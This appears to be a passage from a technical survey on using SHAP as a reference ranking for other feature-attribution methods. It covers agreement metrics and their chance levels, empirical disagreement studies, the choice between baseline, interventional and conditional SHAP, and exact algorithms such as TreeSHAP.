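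A score also means little unless it's compared with what random rankings would get. On average, random rankings score k/d for feature agreement, 1/d for rank agreement, 1/2 for pairwise agreement and zero for the two correlations. The top-2 feature agreement of 1/2 in the worked example is the lowest possible value, because any two pairs drawn from three features share at least one. With so few features, random scores also vary widely around their averages. Half of all possible orders of three features have a Spearman's correlation of at least 0.5 with SHAP's order. With seven features, the correlations of random orders have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so a score for a single prediction is weak evidence.

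The score also depends on k. In the worked example, feature agreement is 1 for the top feature, 1/2 for the top two and 1 for all three. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that measured agreement between explainers of text models was sensitive to k, and proposed setting k for each input to the number of words whose attributions stand out as peaks. For tabular data, one could similarly cut the list at a large gap, if there is one. A simpler option is to report the score for every k.

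### How much explainers disagree in practice

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much explanation methods disagree on real data. They used the COMPAS data, which has seven features for 4,937 defendants, and a German dataset with 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each dataset. They also explained the predictions of a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic and of an existing image classifier, ResNet-18.

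The six explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and integrated gradients (averages gradients along a path from a baseline). Tree models have no useful gradients, so the researchers ran only LIME and KernelSHAP on them.

The comparison with SHAP is cleanest on COMPAS, which has only seven features. KernelSHAP could use all 128 coalitions of them, so its values were exact. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Rank agreement fell as k rose. Since its chance level doesn't depend on k, this suggests that the explainers agreed more about the top ranks than about the lower ones.

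Some gradient methods consistently agreed with each other, such as the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input with integrated gradients. The plain gradient and integrated gradients consistently disagreed. This looks more like a difference in what the two groups of methods measure than like random error. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad show how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, while the other two take the size of the input into account.

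Krishna and colleagues found stronger disagreement on the German data, which they attribute to its larger number of features. Part of the effect comes from the score itself, however, because the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 1/7 to 1/20. They also found that disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural networks compared with logistic regression, and suggest that the true explanation of a complex model is harder to recover. The worked example shows that interactions can cause disagreement even when neither method fails in this way. Without the interaction term 4ac, SHAP and removal give identical attributions.

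Agreement was much lower for the news sentences. KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. Some of that gap may be estimation error, because KernelSHAP sampled only 500 coalitions for sentences that averaged about 44 words. The researchers checked that more samples hardly changed the attributions, but they measured the change as a distance. A distance can stay small while the top three features change, as Hwang and colleagues found for repeated runs of SHAP.

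For photos, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. They ranked regions of each image, which are usually few. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. A single summary figure would be of little use for results this varied. Sarpong and Commey cite the study for a median Spearman's correlation below 0.5, but it reports no such overall median.

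The study in which people favoured KernelSHAP when choosing between explanations also gives some idea of how the scores relate to people's judgement. For each pair of explainers, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the rank correlation was highest. In 68% of responses, people still said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

#### Columns in relational databases

More recently, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement, at least for some tasks, in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*. They explained neural networks that predict from several linked tables. They used four databases, on clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, with 21 to 140 columns each. Each database had one regression task, such as predicting a driver's average finishing position, and one classification task,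 such as whether a driver will fail to finish a race. They ran two types of network on every task.

Of the four explainers, one removed a single column at a time, and two estimated Shapley values, one with KernelSHAP and the other by averaging over random column orders. The fourth, mask learning, searched for a small set of columns that was enough to preserve the predictions. All four ranked columns globally. Here a coalition's value was the average absolute change in the predictions over many rows, so even the two Shapley methods didn't calculate the local attributions described earlier.

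In the regression tasks, removal and the two Shapley methods agreed closely, while mask learning often differed from them. Agreement was much lower in classification. Removal was a median of 9.3 times faster than KernelSHAP, and Levi-Yosefi and colleagues conclude that it can often replace the Shapley methods. That seems reasonable for a global ranking in a regression task where someone has already checked the agreement, but the study doesn't show that removal would work for single predictions.

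The researchers also report that agreement in regression grew as k increased. Their score compares ranks within the top k and gives all the other columns one shared rank. For two random rankings of many columns, its expected value is about 0.19 when k covers 20% of the columns, 0.42 when it covers half and 0.67 when it covers all of them. Some of the increase therefore comes from how the score is calculated. This doesn't explain the difference between regression and classification, because the same formula applies to both.

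Ties also caused problems, even though the researchers grouped scores within 1% of an explainer's score range. In the driver-position task with one of the networks, every explainer gave its highest score to a driver's finishing order in earlier races. Mask learning also gave other columns the same top score, and alphabetical tie-breaking ranked finishing order fourth.

The two Shapley methods gave different rankings in several tasks. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues checked that both had converged and attributed the differences to how each method makes its estimates. But both methods estimate the same values, so at least one must still have had enough error to change the ranking.

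#### A different ranking for tree models

Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, compared SHAP's local rankings with a ranking based on noise. Their method adds random noise to a feature and calculates the expected squared change in the prediction. The feature with the largest change ranks first, and each next feature is the one that most increases the change when it is made noisy along with those already ranked. For trees, the calculation needs no sampling.

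They used datasets on wine quality, house prices and Parkinson's disease, with 8 to 17 features each, and three levels of noise. The table gives the share of inputs for which both methods had the same features in the top k, in any order. Each range covers all datasets and noise levels.

| Model | Same top feature | Same top 2 | Same top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 33–76% | 14–61% | 3–51% |
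| Up to 40 trees | 13–57% | 3–24% | 1–10% |

With the least noise, the rankings for the larger models had the same top feature as SHAP's for 13% to 19% of inputs. Picking a feature at random would match SHAP's top feature for 6% to 13%, depending on the dataset. More noise raised the agreement on the top feature in every case. That makes sense, because a little noise shows how the output responds near the actual value, whereas SHAP measures the effect of the value being missing.

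The low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, and further tests gave mixed results. The noise-based ranking almost always did better on the measure it was designed to optimise. When the researchers removed the top features and retrained the models, SHAP's ranking did better. When they replaced the top features with random values, the noise-based ranking did better on house prices at the two lower noise levels, and the rankings didn't differ significantly on the other datasets.

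### High global correlations can hide local disagreement

The average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* look like much stronger agreement, but they compare global rankings, each based on up to 5,000 rows. Two explainers can have the same averages and disagree on every row:

| | SHAP, feature a | SHAP, feature b | Other method, feature a | Other method, feature b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
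| First prediction | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second prediction | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

Both global rankings put feature *a* first, so their correlation is 1. For each single prediction, the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1. Real explainers are unlikely to disagree on every prediction like this, but a global score can't rule that out.

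A single correlation can be misleading, even as a summary of global agreement. For a tree model of electrical grid stability, the paper's method and TreeSHAP had a correlation of 0.965 but different top features. The difference hardly matters, because four features were almost tied, each with 13% to 14% of the total importance. For a tree model of bicycle hire, the correlation was only 0.762, although both methods had the same top two features.

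Most of that shortfall came from one feature. TreeSHAP ranked it third of eight, with 9.9% of the importance, and the other method ranked it seventh, with 1.5%. This is probably because the paper's scores include only a feature's effect on its own, while SHAP values also include a share of its interactions with other features.

Scoring each prediction separately avoids the averaging problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* does this for features inside a language model by correlating each sentence's ranking with the measured effects of removing features from that sentence. It also notes that features that rank high globally are often inactive in a given sentence. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a global ranking scores badly partly because it includes such features.

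### What a comparison should report

A reader first needs to know that both methods explained the same output of the same model, for the same rows and features. Sarpong and Commey also want studies to report each method's assumptions, such as the value function and the reference input, because many disagreements can be traced to them. In the database study, removal and the two Shapley methods all filled a missing column with its average or most common value, so the replacement values can't explain any differences among their rankings. Mask learning drew random values instead, so its different rankings could come from the replacement values, its different aim or both.

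The report should say whether the SHAP ranking was exact or estimated and, if estimated, how many samples were used. It should also say whether features were ranked by absolute or signed values, how ties were broken, and which k was used. One score for the top of the list and one for the whole list are usually enough if each is reported with its chance level. For local explanations, the spread of scores across predictions matters as much as the average, since an average of 0.5 could mean moderate agreement on every prediction or perfect agreement on some and none on others. Publishing the attributions would let other researchers calculate different scores.

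It also helps to say which features changed rank and why. In the worked example, both methods rank a first and the signs match for every feature, but b and c are reversed because removal counts the whole interaction toward both a and c. These details are more useful to a reader than the Spearman's correlation of 0.5, which conveys very little by itself.

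## Which version of SHAP should supply the reference ranking?

Every worked example so far has filled in absent features with zeros. Using other values can change the ranking, even for the same model and input. So can explaining a different form of the output or grouping a feature's values. No version of SHAP suits every comparison, so the reference should measure what the tested explainer is meant to measure. For explainers of a model's own behaviour, that usually means interventional SHAP.

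### Three ways to fill in absent features

Let x be the input, S the features present and S̄ the features absent. The three value functions, in the form that Marzouk and colleagues give them, are

$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{interventional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

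where r is one fixed reference input and z is a row drawn at random from the data.

Baseline SHAP takes all missing values from the reference input r, so its attributions explain why the output differs from the output for r. This lets the analyst choose the comparison. For a rejected loan applicant, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* suggests a reference that matches the applicant on features they can't change, such as age. Those features get zero attribution, so only features the applicant could change can rank at the top.

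There may be no natural choice of baseline. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with an all-zero baseline. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the predictions are identical. A baseline of average values removes the discrepancy in this model, but no real person has the average value for gender.

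Interventional SHAP fills in missing features with values from background rows, ignoring the values of the features present, and averages the model's outputs. It measures how the model responds when someone overwrites its inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional SHAP values equal the average of the baseline SHAP values over all background rows.

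Conditional SHAP averages the model's output over rows that share the input's values for the features present. It measures how much knowing those values changes the expected output, so it depends on correlations in the data as well as the model.

The interventional and conditional versions give the same values if the features are independent, because knowing some features then gives no information about the others. Zero correlation isn't enough in general, since it rules out only straight-line relationships. Features in real datasets are rarely independent.

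Readers can't tell from the word "SHAP" alone which version a study used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but suggested ignoring the dependence between features to make the estimates practical. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP therefore typically compute interventional values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default but also offer a "path-dependent" one, which takes its assumptions about the data from the tree. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes the conditional version as the standard one.

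### How the background changes the order

The worked example had the model f = 2a − 3b + 4ac and the input a = b = c = 1. With an all-zero baseline, the attributions were 4, −3 and 2. Now suppose that a and c are 0 in every background row, but b is 1 in two thirds of them. Interventional SHAP averages the baseline attributions over these rows:

| Background row | Share of rows | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
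| a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 | 1/3 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 4 | −1 | 2 |

The SHAP ranking changes from a, b, c to a, c, b. Having b = 1 instead of 0 still lowers the output by 3, but most rows already have b = 1, so b does little to distinguish this input. The attributions now add up to 5, the difference between the prediction of 3 and the average background output of −2.

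This would also change the result of a comparison. The removal method in the previous section ranked the features a, c, b, so its Spearman correlation with SHAP would rise from 0.5 to 1, even though the method would be no more accurate than before.

Analysts often shorten the calculation by using a small background, and the way they shrink it can change the ranking. One method, K-Means, replaces the data with the centres of a few clusters. Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP rankings from small backgrounds with those from the full training data, using a credit dataset with ten features. For a decision tree, the top three features differed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but in only 6% with 100 randomly drawn rows. K-Means gave much more consistent results from run to run, since random rows vary with each draw, but its results explain predictions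 relative to the cluster centres, which are a different background from the full training data.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 10 points for a high income and 2 for a long time in their job, and doesn't use their postcode. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have been in their job for a long time, and half live in a wealthy postcode. For 80% of applicants, a high income and a wealthy postcode go together, meaning they have both or neither. Time in the job is independent of both. An applicant with all three advantages scores 12, compared with an average of 6.

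In interventional SHAP, postcode gets zero because changing it never changes the score. In conditional SHAP, learning the postcode first raises the expected score from 6 to 9, since 80% of people in wealthy postcodes have high incomes. Learning it after income adds nothing, so postcode gets 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. Income adds 5 if it comes before postcode and 2 if it comes after, so it gets 3.5.

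| Feature | Interventional attribution | Rank | Conditional attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Job tenure | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

The conditional SHAP ranking places postcode, which the model does not use, above a feature that it does use. An explanation method that correctly gave postcode no importance would therefore score lower when checked against this ranking.

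The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index to the features being explained, though the model didn't use it. Interventional SHAP gave it no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the importance of the other features. A conditional ranking can therefore depend on which unused features the analyst includes.

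Conditional SHAP also requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. The most direct approach is to average over rows that match the input exactly, but this fails when features are continuous. If no other row shares any of the input's values, whichever feature is added first accounts for the entire difference from the average, so every feature gets the same attribution and there is no ranking. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reports that adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset of 442 diabetes patients had this effect. Including near matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. Other approaches assume a particular distribution or train a separate model to fill in the missing values.

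#### How far the versions differ on larger problems

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, generated data from known distributions so they could calculate conditional values exactly. They explained a neural network whose features had pairwise correlations of 0.5. Standard SHAP, which assumes independent features, had a Pearson's correlation of 0.81 with the exact conditional values. SHAPR, which accounts for the dependence, reached 0.93, and LIME reached 0.71. Standard SHAP probably fell short partly because it estimates interventional rather than conditional values, so even an error-free version could not be expected to score 1.

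*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measured how rankings change when values drawn regardless of the other features are replaced with values from similar rows, using its own feature scores for 20 predictions per dataset. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data, but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. In many comparisons, different explainers disagree no more than that.

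*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP on five datasets, mostly about financial risk. Two versions that ignore the link between present and absent features agreed with each other, while the zero baseline and the conditional version differed from them. The researchers used neural networks to approximate every version. For the conditional version, the network found the same top feature as a more thorough KernelSHAP calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the interventional version. Approximation error may therefore explain part of why the conditional version differed.

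### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data?

The case for interventional SHAP is that an explanation of a model should describe what the model does. If a bank's model ignores postcode, an explanation that ranks postcode second could lead an auditor to accuse the bank of using it. In a 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

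This test could hardly have come out otherwise. In a linear model, the interventional attribution is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. The experiment illustrates what interventional SHAP measures, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants are better served by it.

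One reason to prefer conditional SHAP is the objection, raised earlier, that the interventional version gives the model impossible rows. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) also cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Conditional SHAP is useful when people care more about the world than about a particular model. It can also reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature it officially excludes, although a simple check of correlations can do this too.

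To test this second use, the 2020 paper simulated a drug response from the activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000 measured in leukaemia patients. The researchers fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick out a few features from each correlated group. When they ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value, the conditional version found more of the 40 than the interventional one at every position in the list. They then fitted an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, and the model itself spread the credit. A researcher looking for genes could therefore change the model instead of the version of SHAP.

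Evidence from users doesn't settle which version should supply the reference ranking. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with different versions of SHAP or no explanation. No version reliably improved their accuracy over 3,735 reviews. Conditional explanations did make them more confident, which is worrying without a reliable gain in accuracy.

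Interventional SHAP seems the better choice for a reference ranking, because most explainers are meant to describe a model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional version where features have a meaningful structural link. Conditional SHAP is the better reference for an explainer meant to account for correlations.

### Label, probability or log-odds

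SHAP can explain at least three outputs of a classifier: the class label, the probability of a class, and the log-odds, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The log-odds stretches differences near 0 and 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 changes the log-odds more than going from 0.4 to 0.9 does, even though the change in probability is much smaller.

Suppose an input has a predicted probability of 0.9 and there are two background rows. The first row differs from the input only in feature a and has a probability of 0.4. The second differs only in feature b and has a probability of 0.999. Each feature accounts for the whole difference between the input and its row, and interventional SHAP averages over the two rows, so each feature's SHAP value is half that difference.

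| Output explained | Input | First row | Second row | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (1 if p ≥ 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | a, b |
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.25 | −0.05 | a, b |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | −0.41 | 6.91 | 1.30 | −2.35 | b, a |

Feature b ranks first only when SHAP explains the log-odds. That ranking would mislead someone who wants to know what decided the outcome, since b never changes the label, but it is more informative for someone who needs to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from 1 in 1,000. Explaining the label also tends to leave many features tied at zero, which makes it a poor basis for ranking a long list. An explainer that works on probabilities may rank features differently from SHAP on log-odds, even if both are exact.

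### Regrouping a feature's values

Even the way a dataset records a feature can change the feature's rank. Hwang and colleagues (2025) used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict from eight features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used XGBoost, a common method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

In one example, the trained model stayed the same and only the data given to the explainer changed. Age was divided into 12 intervals of equal width, and each person's age was replaced with the median age in their interval. For one person, the SHAP value of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

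In a separate set of experiments, they retrained the model each time they regrouped the values. Age's rank shifted by up to 20 places for some people. With only eight features, a shift that large is possible only if the ranking counts the other features' yes-or-no columns separately. When age had originally ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. These shifts are less surprising than the first example, because a model trained on coarser ages may actually rely less on age.

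The researchers also showed how a company could exploit this to hide its use of a protected feature. Without changing the model, they searched for age intervals that would push age as far down the average ranking as possible. They counted an explanation as faithful if its attributions still added up to the model's original decision, and they required the explanations to be at least as faithful as those from equal-width intervals. In the income data, the explanations were faithful for 89% to 95% of people, depending on the number of intervals. Merging categories of race also worked. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, while 98% of explanations remained faithful. But this test of faithfulness is lenient, since very different attributions can add up to the same yes-or-no decision.

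An honest analyst might choose similar groups to make a chart easier to read. If SHAP then receives age intervals while the tested explainer receives exact ages, the comparison partly measures the effect of the grouping.

### Settings to fix before a comparison

Analysts should fix these settings before they see any scores. Otherwise they could try several backgrounds and report the one that gives the highest agreement, which in the worked example would be the difference between a correlation of 0.5 and a perfect one. The settings to publish are:

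- the output explained, including the class and whether it is a label, probability or log-odds
- the full list of features, with any groups, intervals or codes
- the version of SHAP
- the reference input or the background rows, and how the analyst chose them
- for conditional SHAP, the method of estimating the missing values

The version should follow from the tested explainer's claim:

| What the explainer claims to measure | Matching reference |
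|---|---|
| Each feature's share of the difference from one reference input | Baseline SHAP with the same reference input |
| Each feature's share of the difference from typical inputs, according to the model alone | Interventional SHAP with the same background rows |
| Each feature's share of the difference from a chosen group, such as approved applicants | Interventional SHAP with that group as the background |
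| How much each feature reveals about the output, including through correlated features | Conditional SHAP with the same estimate of the dependence |

Integrated gradients, for example, belongs in the first row because it divides the change in the model's output from a chosen baseline among the features. A plain gradient doesn't fit any row because it measures sensitivity to small changes. The matching version of SHAP may be much harder to compute exactly than the others, and if it has to be estimated, the reference ranking will contain some error.

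If the rankings still differ, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking the output and features first, then the value functions and baselines, and then the error in each method's estimates. They would report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. If the explainer's claim is too vague to pick out one version, the analyst can score it against both interventional and conditional SHAP. A large gap between the two scores would mean the result depends on the choice of reference.

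## For which kinds of model can an exact SHAP ranking be computed?

Analysts can compute an exact SHAP ranking for any model with few features, and for linear models, sums of decision trees and several other families even with hundreds of features. For most neural networks with many inputs, no known method is both exact and fast, and there are good theoretical reasons to think that none exists. Whether an exact ranking is practical also depends on the version of SHAP and the model output being explained. For example, a boosted classifier can have an exact ranking for its log-odds but no practical one for its class label.

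A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of search problems, such as finding settings of many switches that meet a long list of conditions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the settings that meet those conditions. No polynomial-time method is known for either kind of problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

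### Models with few features

Hardness results describe the worst case as the number of features grows, so they don't rule out exact answers for small inputs. Any model with seven features has 128 coalitions, so an exact ranking takes 128 runs of the model with one reference input and at most 12,800 with 100 background rows. Twenty features and 100 rows need about 105 million runs, which is feasible for a small tree but not for a large language model.

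An exact ranking often needs fewer coalitions than this. With a single reference input, any feature that has the reference value gets an attribution of zero, and leaving it out of the coalitions doesn't change the other attributions. If an input has 30 yes-or-no features and differs from the reference on eight of them, 256 coalitions are enough, instead of about a billion. For interventional SHAP, the same saving applies to each background row separately.

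Conditional SHAP also needs an estimate of how the features depend on each other, so a conditional ranking from real data is exact only for that estimate.

### Linear and additive models

A linear model adds up one term per feature, f(x) = β₀ + Σβᵢxᵢ. Because the model is a sum, interventional SHAP needs only the average μⱼ of each absent feature:

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \mu_j$$

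When feature i joins a coalition, its term changes from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ and every other term stays the same. The change is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) for every coalition, so the Shapley average is also βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the formula used in the previous section. The calculation takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature.

The resulting order can differ from the order of the coefficients. A feature with a coefficient of 5 and a value 0.1 above average gets a SHAP value of 0.5, while one with a coefficient of 1 and a value 2 below average gets −2 and ranks higher. The formula holds for interventional SHAP even if the features are correlated, but for conditional SHAP it requires the features to be independent.

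Generalized additive models replace each straight line with a curve fᵢ(xᵢ), and by the same argument, the SHAP value of a feature is the curve's value at xᵢ minus its average. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied when that average is easy to compute, assuming independent features. For models that predict a number, computing the attributions takes polynomial time if each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, or if the curves are splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces). If the curves are neural networks or boosted trees and the features have a very large or continuous range, the problem is #P-hard, because a complicated curve is hard to average over such a range. An analyst who defines the average by a list of background rows avoids this difficulty, since a program can run each curve on each row.

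Exact SHAP values are harder to compute for additive models that return a class. Such a model outputs 1 if the total score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a feature's effect depends on how close the other features have brought the score to the threshold. Bassan and colleagues prove that computing these values is #P-hard for every type of curve they studied, including splines. However, the calculation is still fast if each feature has few possible values and the model's coefficients have low precision. This makes sense because many coalitions then share the same total score, and a program can count them together.

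### How TreeSHAP avoids listing coalitions

Suppose a decision tree predicts 8 for people with a high income and long job tenure, and 0 for everyone else. It splits on income first. Half of the training rows have a high income, and a quarter of those also have long job tenure. We want to explain a prediction of 8.

The original version of TreeSHAP, the path-dependent one, uses these shares to fill in absent features. If a feature is present, the algorithm follows the branch that matches its value. If it is absent, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. Only one leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, has a value other than zero:

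| Features present | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 × 1/2 × 1/4 | 1 |
| income | 8 × 1/4 | 2 |
| tenure | 8 × 1/2 | 4 |
| both | 8 | 8 |

Income adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 2.5. Tenure adds 3 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its attribution is 4.5. The two attributions sum to 7, the difference between 8 and 1.

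For larger trees, the algorithm has to get the same averages without making such a table. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, set out the algebra that makes this possible:

1. Treat each leaf separately. A tree's output is the sum of its leaves' contributions, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. The same rule lets the algorithm add up the results for all the trees in a model.
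2. Ignore every feature that doesn't appear on the path to the leaf, because it can't change that leaf's contribution.
3. Give each remaining feature a multiplier. In the example, having income present doubles the leaf's contribution and having tenure present quadruples it. If the input's value leads away from the leaf, the multiplier is zero.
4. Add up the coalitions of each size together, because the Shapley weight depends only on size.

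If R is the leaf's contribution with every feature absent and qⱼ is the multiplier of feature j, adding feature i to coalition S changes the contribution by

$$R\,(q_i - 1)\prod_{j \in S} q_j$$

The algorithm therefore needs the sum of these products over all coalitions of each size. Suppose the other features on the path have multipliers 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying out one bracket per feature gives

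$$(1+2y)(1+4y)(1+3y) = 1 + 9y + 26y^2 + 24y^3$$

The 26 is the total for all three coalitions of size two, 2×4 + 2×3 + 4×3. With 20 other features, multiplying in one bracket at a time takes about 200 multiplications, even though the features form more than a million coalitions. For the next feature, the algorithm removes one bracket and puts another back.

Sarpong and Commey give TreeSHAP's running time as O(TLD²) for T trees with L leaves each and a maximum depth of D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, TLD² is about 2.3 million. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the method could handle the mortality model's 79 features.

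The Saabas method, an older shortcut for trees, follows the input's path and credits each change in expected output to the feature used at that split. In the example, the expected output goes from 1 to 2 at the income split and from 2 to 8 at the tenure split, so income gets 1 and tenure gets 6. Lundberg and colleagues point out that this uses only one order of adding the features, the order of the splits. The method therefore favours splits further down the tree, and making a feature more important to the model can lower its score.

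Wettenstein and colleagues have since found a faster way to calculate the path-dependent values. They include each of the other features with probability p, calculate the average change from adding feature i, and then average over all p from 0 to 1. For income in the example, the average change is 1 + 3p, which again averages 2.5. Their program evaluates such expressions at eight fixed values of p, which is exact in theory for paths with up to 16 different features. For longer paths in their tests, the error was no larger than ordinary rounding error. On 12 XGBoost models, the program was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and the XGBoost library has adopted it.

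Even an exact formula can give inexact numbers on a computer. Wettenstein and colleagues note that Linear TreeSHAP, another fast variant, is numerically unstable. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests tree explainers by checking whether the attributions add up to the right total, and treats a gap above 10^−4 as a failure. This check is useful but incomplete, because errors in two attributions can cancel in the sum and still swap the two features in the ranking.

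### Which version of SHAP does TreeSHAP compute?

The path-dependent version can give different rankings for two trees that make identical predictions, as Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in the example, half of the training rows have long tenure and an eighth have both advantages. A tree that splits on tenure first, and only then on income, makes the same predictions. But now half the rows take the long-tenure branch and a quarter of those take the high-income branch, so the multipliers swap:

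| Version | Income | Tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income split first | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Path-dependent, tenure split first | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Interventional | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Conditional | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both standard versions rank the two features as tied, while the path-dependent ranking depends on how the training algorithm arranged the splits. Path-dependent values are exact only for their own value function, so they are a poor reference for other explainers, which can usually use only the model's predictions.

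Interventional TreeSHAP avoids the problem by going through the background rows. For one row and one leaf, let A be the features on the path where only the explained input takes the branch towards the leaf, and B those where only the background row does. A mixture of the two reaches the leaf exactly when all of A is present and all of B is absent. (If neither goes the right way at some split, no mixture reaches the leaf.) With a features in A and b in B, a leaf of value w gives each feature in A

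$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

because the fraction is the chance that, in a random order, this feature comes last among A and before all of B. Each feature in B gets −w·a!(b−1)!/(a+b)! by the same reasoning. No step lists coalitions, but the work grows with the number of background rows.

"Exact TreeSHAP" can therefore refer to either version. Lundberg and colleagues made traversing the tree their default, and Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used. They note that the SHAP library passes path-dependent requests for XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code. Accounts of the current default differ, so it is safest to request the interventional version explicitly and supply the background rows.

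### SHAP is as hard as averaging the model's output

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that when features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. Exact SHAP values can therefore be computed in polynomial time if and only if the model's expected output can be.

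One direction is easy, because subtracting all the attributions from the prediction leaves the expected output.

For the other direction, suppose a program can compute the expected output for any set of independent features. Take d yes-or-no features and an input in which all of them are 1. With probability q, fix each feature at 1, and otherwise draw it as usual. The features are still independent, only more likely to be 1, so the program can compute the new expected output. But fixing features at random also amounts to drawing a random coalition. If Vₖ is the total of v(S) over all coalitions of size k, the expected output is

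$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} q^k (1-q)^{d-k}\, V_k$$

Running the program for d + 1 values of q gives d + 1 linear equations, enough to solve for all the totals Vₖ. For example, if the model multiplies two features that are each 1 half the time, V₀ = 1/4, V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1, and the sum is ((1 + q)/2)² for every q. The Shapley value of one more feature depends on the model only through these totals, which the analyst finds twice, once with that feature fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0.

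When the features are independent, exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees and factorization machines, because the outputs of these models are easy to average. Factorization machines add interactions between pairs of features to a linear model.

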